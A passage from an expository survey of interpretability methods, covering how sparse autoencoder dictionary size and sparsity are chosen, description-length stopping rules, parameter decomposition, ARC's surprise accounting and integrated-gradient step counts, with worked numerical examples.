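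A neuron can also look more or less unified depending on whether the label describes its inputs or its effect. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires on text about a password-cracking program, John the Ripper, and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". An earlier automated label, which described only when the neuron fires, didn't mention "John".

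They found that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once, but a neuron could still contribute a legal concept in one passage and a cooking concept in another. Someone using its label to predict what it does in new text would need to know about both concepts.

Liu and colleagues count many more concepts per neuron, with averages of 4.5 to 5.5 in the layers they studied in Llama 3.1 8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. This is probably partly because they divide concepts more finely. One Llama neuron received three labels: the word "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns associated with notable institutions, and populated places anywhere in the world. These overlap so much that someone else could reasonably count them as one concept with a few especially strong examples.

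Whether a label is accepted also depends on the text used to test it. OpenAI warned that even labels with high scores could do very poorly on text unlike the test passages, and *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes a similar point in response to the Goodfire results. In a collection of court judgments, the invented neuron might never fire on a cooking term, and the label "legal terms" would then pass even if the sample included every firing.

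## How the size of a sparse dictionary is set

A trained model has a fixed number of neurons, but researchers choose how many latents an SAE has and how many are active per token on average (L0). They make both choices before labelling latents or tracing circuits, so the choices determine which units later explanations can use.

### The price of an active latent

In its basic form, SAE training minimises a loss with two terms:

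loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + 2λ Σ fᵢ

Here x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation x, and fᵢ, the strength of latent i, can't be negative. The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes latent activity, weighted by λ (the 2 simplifies the arithmetic below). Each latent's direction has length 1, because otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by pairing long directions with tiny values of fᵢ.

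Suppose an activation has a component of size c along one latent's direction. If the latent is active at f, the remaining squared error is (c − f)² and the sparsity penalty is 2λf. Their sum is smallest at f = c − λ, or at zero if c is below λ. With λ = 1, a component of 5 activates the latent at 4, while a component of 0.8 leaves it inactive. So for every latent on every token, λ is the threshold below which a component is not reconstructed, and it also makes each active latent weaker than accurate reconstruction requires.

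Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this weakening with a design called TopK. It drops the penalty and instead keeps the k most active latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so L0 is fixed at k.

In SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty, changing the dictionary size also changes L0, the average number of latents active per token. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports results for SAEs trained on GPT-2 small with the same penalty at every size. Doubling the dictionary from 768 to 1,536 latents cut the squared error from 2.72 to 2.22 but raised L0 from 35.2 to 39.5. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from using more latents per token.

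### Conventions and targets

The simplest way to choose a size is to multiply the width of the activation, the number of values in x, by a conventional expansion factor, such as Marks and colleagues' 64. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) used a factor of 4 for networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. This gave 16,384 latents for OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter network. They then tried several values of λ and kept the one that gave an L0 nearest 50. On one set of tasks, about 50 of OpenVLA's latents were active at a time, and they left 19.5% of the variance unexplained.

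The target L0 of 50 didn't suit every network. In simulations with a network called π0.5, the researchers trained SAEs at six places. At four of them, this target gave worse reconstructions than predicting the average activation, so they chose other penalties there and ended up with L0s of 66 and 125 at one layer. For a third network, they aimed for an L0 of about 80.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, describes experiments by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso in which too low an L0 produced latents that mixed correlated features, while too high an L0 produced a different kind of meaningless mixture. They concluded that many commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. Chanin later found that, even on artificial data with known features, the L0 that gave the most accurate directions differed from the one that gave the most accurate firing patterns. Choosing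 an L0 therefore requires deciding which kind of accuracy matters more, even when the right features are known.

### Compute budgets and scaling laws

For large models, computing power has often limited the size of the dictionary. Following earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, Gao and colleagues looked for the lowest error they could reach with a given amount of compute. They also trained SAEs of each size until the error stopped improving, which takes more compute but shows how low the error can get at each size.

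Gao and colleagues call it "arguably unprincipled" to choose the dictionary size that gives the lowest reconstruction error for a given compute budget. A bigger dictionary can reach a lower error just because it has more latents to choose from, and researchers are interested in the latents rather than the reconstructions. Their largest sparse autoencoder had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens.

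The nominal size can also be misleading, because some latents stop firing during training. Gao and colleagues note that only 12 million of the 34 million latents were still alive in an SAE that Anthropic trained in 2024. In their own largest SAE, 7% were dead.

They fitted a formula that predicts the error from the number of latents, n, and the number active per token, k. For k = 32, their published coefficients give roughly

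error = 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20

An error of 1 is what one would get by always predicting the average activation. The table shows the predicted errors at several sizes.

| Latents | Predicted error | Gain from doubling again |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.419 | 0.0234 |
| 262,144 | 0.395 | 0.0209 |
| 524,288 | 0.375 | 0.0187 |
| 16.8 million | 0.299 | 0.0106 |
| 33.6 million | 0.288 | 0.0095 |

Each doubling of the dictionary removes about 11% of the first term, whatever the starting size, so the curve flattens steadily and has no bend to mark a stopping point. A rule that stops when doubling would gain less than 0.02 gives a dictionary of about 524,000 latents. Halving that threshold to 0.01 makes the dictionary 64 times larger, or about 34 million latents, if the formula still holds at twice the largest size trained.

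The constant 0.20 is only the value that the fitted curve approaches. Gao and colleagues suggest that it may reflect unstructured noise in the activations, but Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has proved it irreducible.

Whether an SAE met a target level of fidelity would depend on how fidelity was measured. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their largest SAE's reconstructions, the model kept 98.2% of its performance, on a scale where setting the activations to zero counts as 0%. But it predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE could pass a 95% target on the first measure and look badly incomplete on the second.

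### Stopping when doubling gains little

*What Cohort INRs Encode and Where to Freeze Them* (2026) gives a small worked example of a saturation rule. The researchers studied networks that store images by mapping each pixel's position to its colour. For layers of 256 neurons, they tried SAEs with 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 latents, and k from 4 to 128. To measure fidelity, they put the reconstructed activations back into the network and compared the resulting image with the original in decibels (dB).

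Doubling the dictionary beyond 2,048 latents improved the image by less than 0.5 dB on average in one of the two network types. The image measure was uninformative in the other type, but gains measured on the activations themselves were negligible in both. A saturation rule would therefore set the dictionary size at 2,048 latents.

The researchers chose 4,096 latents as a compromise that did well on all their measures, including the share of latents in use. Their deciding criterion was how localised the latents were, meaning how small a part of the image each one responded to. Larger dictionaries always did better on this, so that criterion alone would have favoured 8,192 latents, the largest size they tried. But when they used 4,096 latents for the networks in the main study, 59 to 74% of them were dead in the last two layers of one network type.

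The 0.5 dB threshold is also less strict than it sounds, because a 0.5 dB improvement cuts the squared error by about 11%. In the GPT-4 formula for k = 32, each doubling of dictionary size reduces even the size-dependent part of the error by slightly less than that. The two studies measured different errors, but a 0.5 dB rule applied to that formula would stop at the smallest size tried.

### Whether splitting ever ends

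If reconstruction doesn't give a stopping point, the structure of the data might. As an SAE grows, a broad latent often splits into narrower ones, and one could hope that this ends once every latent stands for a single indivisible feature. In June 2026, Dorrell, in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, showed that the basic loss doesn't work this way. The argument, which builds on earlier work by Bach and colleagues, goes as follows:

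1. Suppose a data point activates two latents with different directions, v₁ and v₂, at strengths f₁ and f₂. Apart from the fixed offset b, its reconstruction is r = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂.
2. The penalty is 2λ(f₁ + f₂). Because two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, f₁ + f₂ is greater than the length of r.
3. A new latent that points along r can produce the same reconstruction alone, with a smaller penalty.
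4. If latents are plentiful, the same replacement lowers the loss for every data point that uses more than one latent. The result is an optimal dictionary with one latent per data point.

For example, if the two directions are at right angles and the strengths are 3 and 4, separate latents have a total activity of 7. A single latent along the sum of the two components has an activity of only 5.

A dictionary doesn't always need one latent per data point, because points on the same ray from b can share a latent and points within λ of b don't need one. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on cross-shaped two-dimensional data, only four latents were active, one for each arm. Splitting can therefore end early if the data lie on a few rays, but a language model's activations are unlikely to do so.

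The argument assumes that training finds the best possible solution and chooses the activations separately for every data point. A real SAE computes them with a simple learned encoder, which limits the activations it can produce. The theory also requires a dictionary of N(N + 1)/2 latents for N data points, or about 500 billion latents for a million data points, to guarantee that training can't get stuck in an inferior solution. The result therefore shows which solutions minimize the loss, but doesn't establish what an SAE of ordinary size will do.

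TopK SAEs have no such penalty, but they have a similar problem in the limit. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly while being "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

Dorrell also derives an exact test for when to stop. A new latent can't reduce the loss if no data point has an error longer than λ. This follows from the earlier calculation, because a latent pointing along an error of length c is active only if c is greater than λ. The test comes from the loss itself, but someone still has to choose λ, and one unusual token with a large error is enough to fail it. A loss that included the dictionary as well as the activity, as description length does, would penalize each extra latent.

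Splitting can occur even when the data has no finer features to find. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues that used data from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. The data had only two true features, yet for a wide range of penalties, a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two. Finding more latents in a larger SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model has more features.

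### What changes as a dictionary grows

A larger SAE can split one latent into several more specific ones. In an Anthropic example, a small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, while a larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. Either description could be useful, depending on what the researcher wanted to know.

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose one latent stands for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short". If their directions are at right angles and each has a strength of 1, the total activity is 2. But if the direction of the "short" latent combines the two, that latent alone can produce the same reconstruction with an activity of about 1.41. The general latent then stops firing on "short", even though the word starts with S.

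Shi and colleagues report that Chanin and colleagues found this pattern in Google's Gemma 2 2B. One latent identified words starting with S fairly well (its F1 score was 0.81) but did not activate on "short". Ablating a separate latent for "short" reduced the model's score for the correct first letter by more than 6 relative to the other letters, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. Across many SAEs, average absorption rates reached about 35%, and they rose with dictionary size and sparsity. These rates cover only first-letter spelling and depend on thresholds the researchers set by hand.

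Dorrell explains absorption and splitting in the same way. If a "labrador" latent fires only when a "dog" latent does, the pair can't be optimal unless they point in exactly the same direction. The loss favours latents that fire on different inputs, such as one for labradors and another for all other dogs. In an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, none of 14 million pairs of latents broke this rule. The absence of general latents alongside specific ones in an SAE is therefore not evidence that the model lacks a hierarchy of concepts.

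A third effect is composition. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could have six latents and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE could have nine, one for each combination, and represent a blue square with one latent. The larger dictionary is sparser, but its latents don't show that colour and shape are separate.

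Smaller dictionaries have errors too. An SAE with too few latents can merge correlated features into one, which Chanin and colleagues call hedging, and it may have no latent for a rare concept. In the SAEBench benchmark, increasing the size from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and label scores for all seven SAE designs. But absorption got worse in every design except Matryoshka SAEs, which train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones. The best size depends on which of these results a researcher cares about.

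### Whether any size gives canonical units

Leask and colleagues tested whether one dictionary size could be the right one. They define canonical units as unique (there is only one such set), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit can be divided further).

Researchers tested completeness by moving latents from a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) into a smaller one. They classed a latent as novel if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller SAE (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). In one GPT-2 small SAE, 657 of the 1,536 latents were novel compared with an SAE half the size. One of them fired on "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's squared error was 3.29, against 2.70 at other times. The larger SAE's error rose by only half as much. Adding novel latents generally improved the smaller SAE's reconstructions, so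 the smaller SAE had been missing information as well as describing things too coarsely.

Researchers tested whether latents can be broken into smaller parts by training a second SAE on the directions of the first SAE's latents. This "meta-SAE" described 49,152 directions with 2,304 latents of its own, using about four for each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

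The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that large ones are composite. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the researchers didn't test whether the model itself builds "Einstein" from those parts. They also studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task, though they have no method for predicting the best size.

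### Agreement between training runs

If an SAE finds real features, a second SAE trained from a different random start should find them too. Leask and colleagues trained two SAEs with 3,072 latents each on GPT-2 small, and 94% of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Ahmed and colleagues compared the latents they could name in OpenVLA. Two runs shared 81 to 83% of them, and 73% of the shared ones had the same name in both runs.

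In *Beyond SAEs* (October 2026), Choi, Lim and colleagues measured agreement across several dictionary sizes. They used two vision models and two language models, all with activations 768 numbers wide, and trained dictionaries at 4, 8 and 16 times that width. They set L0 to about 32, 64 or 128 and ran each combination from three random starts. They compared six SAE designs with their own method, ConSDL, which replaces the encoder with a separate search for the best activations on each input.

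Matched latents from different ConSDL runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, 17.6% higher than the average for the SAEs. The difference was clearest in large dictionaries. For the vision model CLIP, at 16 times the width, about 9,000 of ConSDL's 12,288 latents had close matches in the other runs, compared with about 4,000 for a standard SAE. As the dictionaries grew, the number of reproducible latents kept rising for ConSDL but rose slowly or levelled off for most of the SAEs, especially in the vision models.

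This suggests enlarging the dictionary until the number of reproducible latents stops rising. That rule would at least avoid adding latents that depend on the random start, but the resulting size would depend on the training method as well as the model. On CLIP, the rule might stop early for a standard SAE, while ConSDL was still adding reproducible latents at the largest size tested. One ConSDL latent for golden retrievers in a small dictionary corresponded to six in a large one, for details such as fur, tails and muzzles. The standard SAE kept nearly the same broad latent at both sizes. L0 also rose from 32 to 128 in this comparison, so dictionary size may not be the only cause of the split.

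Duplicate latents can also inflate the agreement. ConSDL's agreement score on the language model Pythia-160M was slightly higher without its penalty for similar latents (0.84 instead of 0.81), but 3,191 of its latents were duplicates. Choi and colleagues found that agreement between runs closely tracked the recovery of known features in artificial data, with a correlation of 0.90 for the latents' directions, which makes agreement a useful check where the true features are unknown. But agreement can't reveal an error that the loss tends to produce in every run. For example, if absorption makes the "starts with S" latent fail to fire on "short" in one SAE, it may well do the same in the next.

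## Description length as a stopping rule

Description length can give researchers a clear reason to stop, because every addition to an explanation also makes the description longer. Reconstruction error gives no such reason, since it keeps falling as a dictionary grows. The idea of using description length comes from the minimum description length (MDL) principle in statistics, which Jorma Rissanen pioneered.

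### Paying for detail in bits

The simplest way to count the bits is a two-part code:

total length = L(M) + L(y | M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the explanation M, and L(y | M) is the number needed to record what M does not predict about the data y. An outcome with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so a coin flip takes one bit and a one-in-a-thousand event takes about ten. Extra detail is worth adding to M only while it reduces L(y | M) by more bits than it adds to L(M).

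The invented neuron fires on 1,000 of a million tokens: 700 legal terms, 150 cooking terms, 100 place names and 50 words with nothing in common. We assume that the text contains 10,000 tokens of each of the three named kinds, and that naming a concept takes 20 bits. The table shows how many bits it takes to specify exactly where the neuron fires.

| Concepts in the label | Bits for the label | Bits for what it leaves over | Total |
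|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11,408 | 11,408 |
| Legal terms | 20 | 7,598 | 7,618 |
| + cooking terms | 40 | 6,900 | 6,940 |
| + place names | 60 | 6,375 | 6,435 |
| + one of the 50 other words | 80 | 6,361 | 6,441 |

Adding "place names" uses 20 bits and saves 525, while adding one of the unrelated words uses 20 bits and saves only about 14. The search therefore stops at three concepts, without anyone having to choose a passing score for the label.

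The result depends on the amount of text, because the savings grow with the number of tokens while the number of bits needed to name a concept stays the same. In a sample of 10,000 tokens with the same proportions, "legal terms" would save 38 bits and "cooking terms" only 7, so the search would end at one concept.

Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, applied this principle to the learned dictionaries engineers used for processing images. They complained that a standard method for removing noise from images had six settings, which users could justify only by how well the results turned out. They proposed finding the best dictionary for each combination of size and sparsity, then choosing the combination with the shortest total code for the dictionary, the activations and the errors.

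They called the resulting algorithms "completely parameter free". But a code length depends on how probable each outcome is, so they had to assume probability distributions for all three parts. Users no longer choose a dictionary size directly, but the assumed distributions affect which size gives the shortest total code.

### Choosing a sparse autoencoder by its code length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied the principle to SAEs. They imagine sending a model's activations to a friend. The sender transmits the decoder once, and then the active latents for each token. With D latents in the dictionary and L0 active on average, the description length per token is at most about

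DL ≲ L0 × (B + log₂ D)

In a dictionary of D latents, it takes log₂ D bits to identify each active latent and B bits to give its strength. A larger dictionary usually needs fewer active latents to reach the same error, but each one takes more bits to identify. The shortest description should therefore lie somewhere between a small, dense dictionary and a huge, very sparse one.

This differs from a full two-part code because the errors don't cost any bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues instead set a limit on the error and compare only the SAEs that meet it:

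1. Choose a tolerance, ε, for the reconstruction error or for the rise in the model's loss when reconstructions replace its activations.
2. Train a set of SAEs with different sizes and sparsities that stay within the tolerance.
3. Round the latents' strengths more and more coarsely until the error would exceed the tolerance. This gives the precision B.
4. Calculate each SAE's description length from how often its latents take each rounded value.
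5. Choose the SAE with the shortest description.

The procedure includes a fidelity threshold, and researchers use description length only to choose among the SAEs that pass it. They first have to train every candidate SAE, which can take a lot of compute, and they can only choose from the sizes they tried.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the procedure on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 0.0150 in mean squared error. About five bits per active latent were enough. The latents looked like whole digits copied from the data in the widest, sparsest SAEs, and like small fragments or points in the narrowest, densest ones. The shortest description came from an SAE between these extremes, whose latents resembled pen strokes that could belong to several digits.

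Strokes are a sensible way to divide up a digit, so the result is encouraging. But the researchers judged the latents by eye, on images whose natural parts are fairly obvious, and it is much harder to know what the parts of a language model's activations should look like. Ayonrinde and colleagues also noticed that dead latents became more common at about the width where description length began to rise. This might offer a signal that takes less compute, but they didn't test it systematically.

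### The GPT-2 example, recalculated

For a language model, Ayonrinde and colleagues gave an illustration instead of running a search. They compared an existing SAE for GPT-2 small with two extremes, using seven bits for each activation strength. At the dense extreme, the sender transmits all 768 activation values. At the sparse extreme, the dictionary has a separate latent for every possible 128-token text, so only one latent is active for any given text.

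| Representation | Calculation | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Existing SAE, L0 = 65, 25,000 latents | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| One latent per possible text | 1 × (7 + 1,999) | 2,006 |
| Raw activations | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |

Both the paper and the forum version of *Interpretability as Compression* give 13,993 for the one-latent case. When a reader asked about the number in the forum comments, one of the researchers explained that they had multiplied 1,999 by 7, but their formula adds the two, which gives 2,006.

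The SAE still has the shortest description, but its advantage over the one-latent dictionary falls from a factor of ten to 1.4. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair, because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance while the two extremes lose nothing. If encoding the remaining 7% took more than about 0.8 bits for each of the 768 values, the SAE's description would no longer be the shortest.

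A more serious problem with the example is that the formula leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionary. This hardly matters for the SAE, because its decoder takes about 134 million bits at seven bits per number, or 0.13 bits per token over a billion tokens.

But a dictionary that memorises the data needs entries only for the activations that occur. With a billion entries, identifying one takes about 30 bits, so the formula gives 37 bits per token. By that count, memorising the data gives a much shorter description than the SAE does, which is what the method should prevent. However, each entry is used only once, so storing the dictionary adds 5,376 bits per token, and the true total is about 5,413. Researchers can safely leave the dictionary out of the total only if it is small compared with the dataset.

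### When it pays to split a latent

Description length also gives a test for whether splitting is worthwhile. Suppose concepts A and B each appear on 10% of tokens. A dictionary could have one latent for each concept and use both when A and B appear together. Or it could have three latents, for A alone, B alone, and both together. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well.

If a latent is simply on or off, and is on with probability p, recording its state takes an average of

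H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

bits per token. If A and B are independent, they appear together on 1% of tokens. Two latents then cost 2 × H(0.10) = 0.938 bits, while three cost 2 × H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.954. The table compares this with a case in which the concepts usually appear together.

| How often A and B appear together | Two latents: bits | Three latents: bits | Two latents: L0 | Three latents: L0 |
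|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens (independent) | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 9% of tokens | 0.938 | 0.598 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Someone minimising L0 would split the latents in both cases, while someone minimising description length would split them only in the second. The two descriptions are equally long when A and B appear together on about 2.5% of tokens, which is a quarter of the times that either one appears.

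This answer depends on coding each latent separately. A code that accounted for how the latents occur together would need the same number of bits for both dictionaries, because they carry the same information. It would need 0.938 bits in the independent case and 0.595 in the other. Ayonrinde and colleagues code the latents separately because they think people need to understand each latent on its own and then combine the explanations, a property they call independent additivity. The requirement is reasonable, but it comes from how people read explanations, not from the principle of finding the shortest code.

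The choice of code also affects absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire where a more specific one does. Suppose that 10% of tokens refer to animals and half of those refer to birds. If an "animal" latent fires on all the animal tokens and a "bird" latent fires on the bird tokens, encoding both takes H(0.10) + H(0.05) = 0.755 bits. If the "animal" latent fires only on animals other than birds, this falls to 2 × H(0.05) = 0.573 bits. With the ordinary code, minimising description length therefore encourages absorption, as minimising L0 does.

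Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a hierarchical code, which records whether a token refers to a bird only if it refers to an animal. This code keeps the general latent and takes H(0.10) + 0.10 × H(0.5) = 0.569 bits. It is the shortest of the three by only 0.004 bits, and the SAE must have the same hierarchy built in.

### What the researcher still has to choose

The choice of tolerance may change which SAE gives the shortest description. The forum version of *Interpretability as Compression* says that the extreme solutions can't always be ruled out, because the result depends partly on the tolerance and the dataset. A commenter asked whether one SAE might give the shorter description at a loose tolerance and another at a strict one. One of the researchers expected this to happen when every SAE uses a fixed precision, but they hadn't tested it rigorously.

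The precision used to record each latent's strength also affects which SAE has the shorter description. Suppose one SAE has 32,768 latents with an L0 of 50, another has 1,048,576 latents with an L0 of 40, and both meet the tolerance. The smaller SAE has the shorter description at four bits per strength (950 bits against 960), but the larger one does at seven (1,080 against 1,100). The procedure measures the precision instead of leaving it to the researcher's judgment, but the measurement depends on the tolerance.

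The shortest description is also not always the easiest to understand, and the forum version says that compression alone doesn't guarantee interpretability. A powerful nonlinear decoder could probably compress the activations further, but the meaning of one latent might then depend on all the others. Independent additivity rules out such decoders, so the method looks for the shortest description only among the kinds its designers think people can read.

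### Dividing up the parameters

Researchers have tried description length on a trained language model by decomposing its parameters, the numbers learned in training, instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced this approach as attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It defines a network's mechanisms as the set of components that gives the shortest description of the network's behaviour per input. The components must add up to the original parameters, as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be simple, meaning that it acts on few directions in few layers.

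Braun and colleagues used description length to derive an ideal loss for APD, then trained on approximations that were easier to calculate. They also set a fixed budget for the number of components active in each batch of inputs. They tested APD on three toy models with known mechanisms, including one that computes more functions than it has neurons, and it recovered the mechanisms in all three with small errors.

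Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues scaled the approach up to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). An intermediate version, stochastic parameter decomposition, had tested components by partly ablating them at random. The new version, VPD, also uses an adversary that searches for the most damaging ablations. It divided the model's 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, each a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind. About 10,000 were still in use after training, and an average of 205 were needed at each token.

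The researchers don't have to know the right number of subcomponents in advance. They recommend starting with too many, because the ones in use are usually sharply separated from the dead ones at the end of training. But they have to choose how heavily to penalise each use of a subcomponent. The decomposition collapses if the penalty is too strong, and too many subcomponents are active at once if it is too weak.

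One of VPD's penalties can be justified in terms of description length. A rounding error in a subcomponent does damage each time the model uses that subcomponent, so frequently used subcomponents have to be specified more precisely. If the damage from each use grows with the square of the rounding error, a subcomponent used four times as often needs one more bit for each of its numbers to keep the total damage the same. Bushnaq and colleagues say they settled on the exact form of the penalty largely by experiment.

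They used description length as an actual stopping rule when grouping subcomponents into larger components. Their cost is

cost = Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

Here k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of token positions where the model needs group i, and rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in the group. The log₂ k term is the description length needed to identify a group, and the α term is the length needed to describe its contents. The algorithm starts with each subcomponent in its own group and merges two groups at a time, usually choosing one of the merges that give the shortest total description, until only one group is left. The researchers then go back to the point where merging stopped shortening the description.

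That point depends on α. If the model needs two subcomponents equally often, and needs one of them a share c of the times it needs the other, merging them reduces the cost when

α < (c / (1 − c)) × (log₂ k / 2)

With 10,000 groups, setting α to 1 merges such a pair if the two occur together more than about 13% of the time. Setting it to 10 raises the threshold to about 60%. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't test many values of α carefully, and they rarely used the groups in their analysis because the individual subcomponents were already fairly easy to interpret. There is little evidence yet on whether the algorithm stopped at the right groups.

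A short description of each input can also be worthless. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a decomposition that has a separate component for every input, each producing exactly the network's output. Only one component is active at a time, but the result is a lookup table that doesn't explain how the network works. VPD guards against this by requiring the output to stay the same when any combination of the supposedly unneeded subcomponents is ablated.

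The trained decomposition met this requirement only partly. The adversary, which searched for damaging ablations, raised the KL divergence from the original model to 0.83 after 20 steps and to 40.2 after 320. Even without an adversary, keeping only the subcomponents that VPD marked as important raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached about 12% of the way through its training.

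Full robustness isn't the goal, because an adversary can combine many tiny, irrelevant effects into a large one. Bushnaq and colleagues have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, but suggest setting the standard by the ablations people are likely to make in practice. They also say that a short description of the parameters in use may not be a short description of the computation, and that nobody has a principled, general way to measure how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

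They suggest that a future version could rank subcomponents by how much they matter for each input. Readers could then choose between a short, rough description and a longer, more accurate one. This would make the trade-off visible, but readers would still have to decide where to stop.

### Proof length and surprise

Some researchers ask for a proof about a network's behaviour instead of a list of parts. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a small transformer trained to find the largest of several numbers. The Alignment Research Center, which supported the work, describes the results in its post *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*.

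The researchers proved several lower bounds on the model's accuracy. Checking every possible input gives the tightest bound but the longest proof. The shortest proof establishes only that accuracy is at least 0%, which is true of any model. Between these extremes, proofs that use more of the model's structure can be shorter for the same bound, or give a tighter bound for the same length. A shorter proof for the same bound is therefore evidence of better understanding. But length and tightness have different units, so researchers still have to decide how much extra length to accept for a tighter bound.

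ARC doubts that this approach will work for large networks. A proof has to allow for the worst case in every interaction between parts, even interactions irrelevant to the behaviour, which loosens the bound. ARC instead proposes "heuristic explanations", which assume that parts are unrelated until someone points out a connection. Mathematicians make the same kind of assumption when they estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. For the model in the proofs paper, ARC's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds, but unlike the bounds, they have no guarantee.

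To judge these explanations, ARC uses surprise accounting, which measures both parts in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first part counts the choices in the explanation that could have been different. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations.

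| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| + the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| + the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Noticing the OR gate makes the behaviour much less surprising, because an OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four possible inputs. The remaining patterns show that the bottom half of the circuit is the opposite of the top half, so one half is always TRUE, which makes the OR of the two always TRUE.

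Many stopping rules would fail at the third row. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates reduces the total by less than a tenth of a bit, so a researcher who stopped when the gains became small would stop at about 107 bits, even though the next step cuts the total to 23. Even with a good measure of explanations, a search that considers one step at a time can miss a much better explanation.

ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation used to produce the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. If no explanation has a lower total than a lookup table, as might happen when a network has memorised unrelated facts, the lookup table is good enough. This tests whether an explanation is finished, and it worked for the circuit because the person analysing it had also built it. For a trained network, ARC expects that it will have to develop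 the explanation alongside the training to track how much optimisation occurred.

The totals also depend on what else the circuit could have been. Counting one bit for the final OR gate assumes that it was equally likely to be an AND. If all 16 possible two-input gates were equally likely, identifying it as an OR would take four bits.

ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters, shows how far this work has to go. ARC argues that fully understanding models with a few hundred parameters probably needs to be easy before researchers can hope to fully understand models with billions. It treats an explanation as a way to estimate a model's loss from its internal workings, and uses surprise accounting to decide whether the understanding is complete. In practice, though, it judges the estimates by their mean squared error.

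## How much of a feature attribution to compute and report

Someone producing a feature attribution has to decide when the scores are accurate enough, and then how many of the scored features to show. Even when the scores are accurate, it can still be unclear how many features to show.

### When to stop adding integration steps

The simplest score for a feature is the gradient, which measures how much the output responds to a small change in that feature. It can mislead where the output has levelled off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example F(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). As x rises from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.993. But the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034, so x looks almost irrelevant.

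Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line to the input x from a baseline x′. The baseline is an input meant to carry no information, such as a black image. The score for feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

(EAP-IG applies the same idea to a circuit's edges.) These scores satisfy the completeness axiom:

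Σ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

Software approximates the integral in integrated gradients with a sum over evenly spaced steps. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the scores add up to the change in output, and adding steps if they don't. They found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to bring the total within 5% of that change, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear.

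The table applies their formula to the example above.

| Steps | Score for x | Gap from 0.993 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.034 | 97% |
| 10 | 0.766 | 23% |
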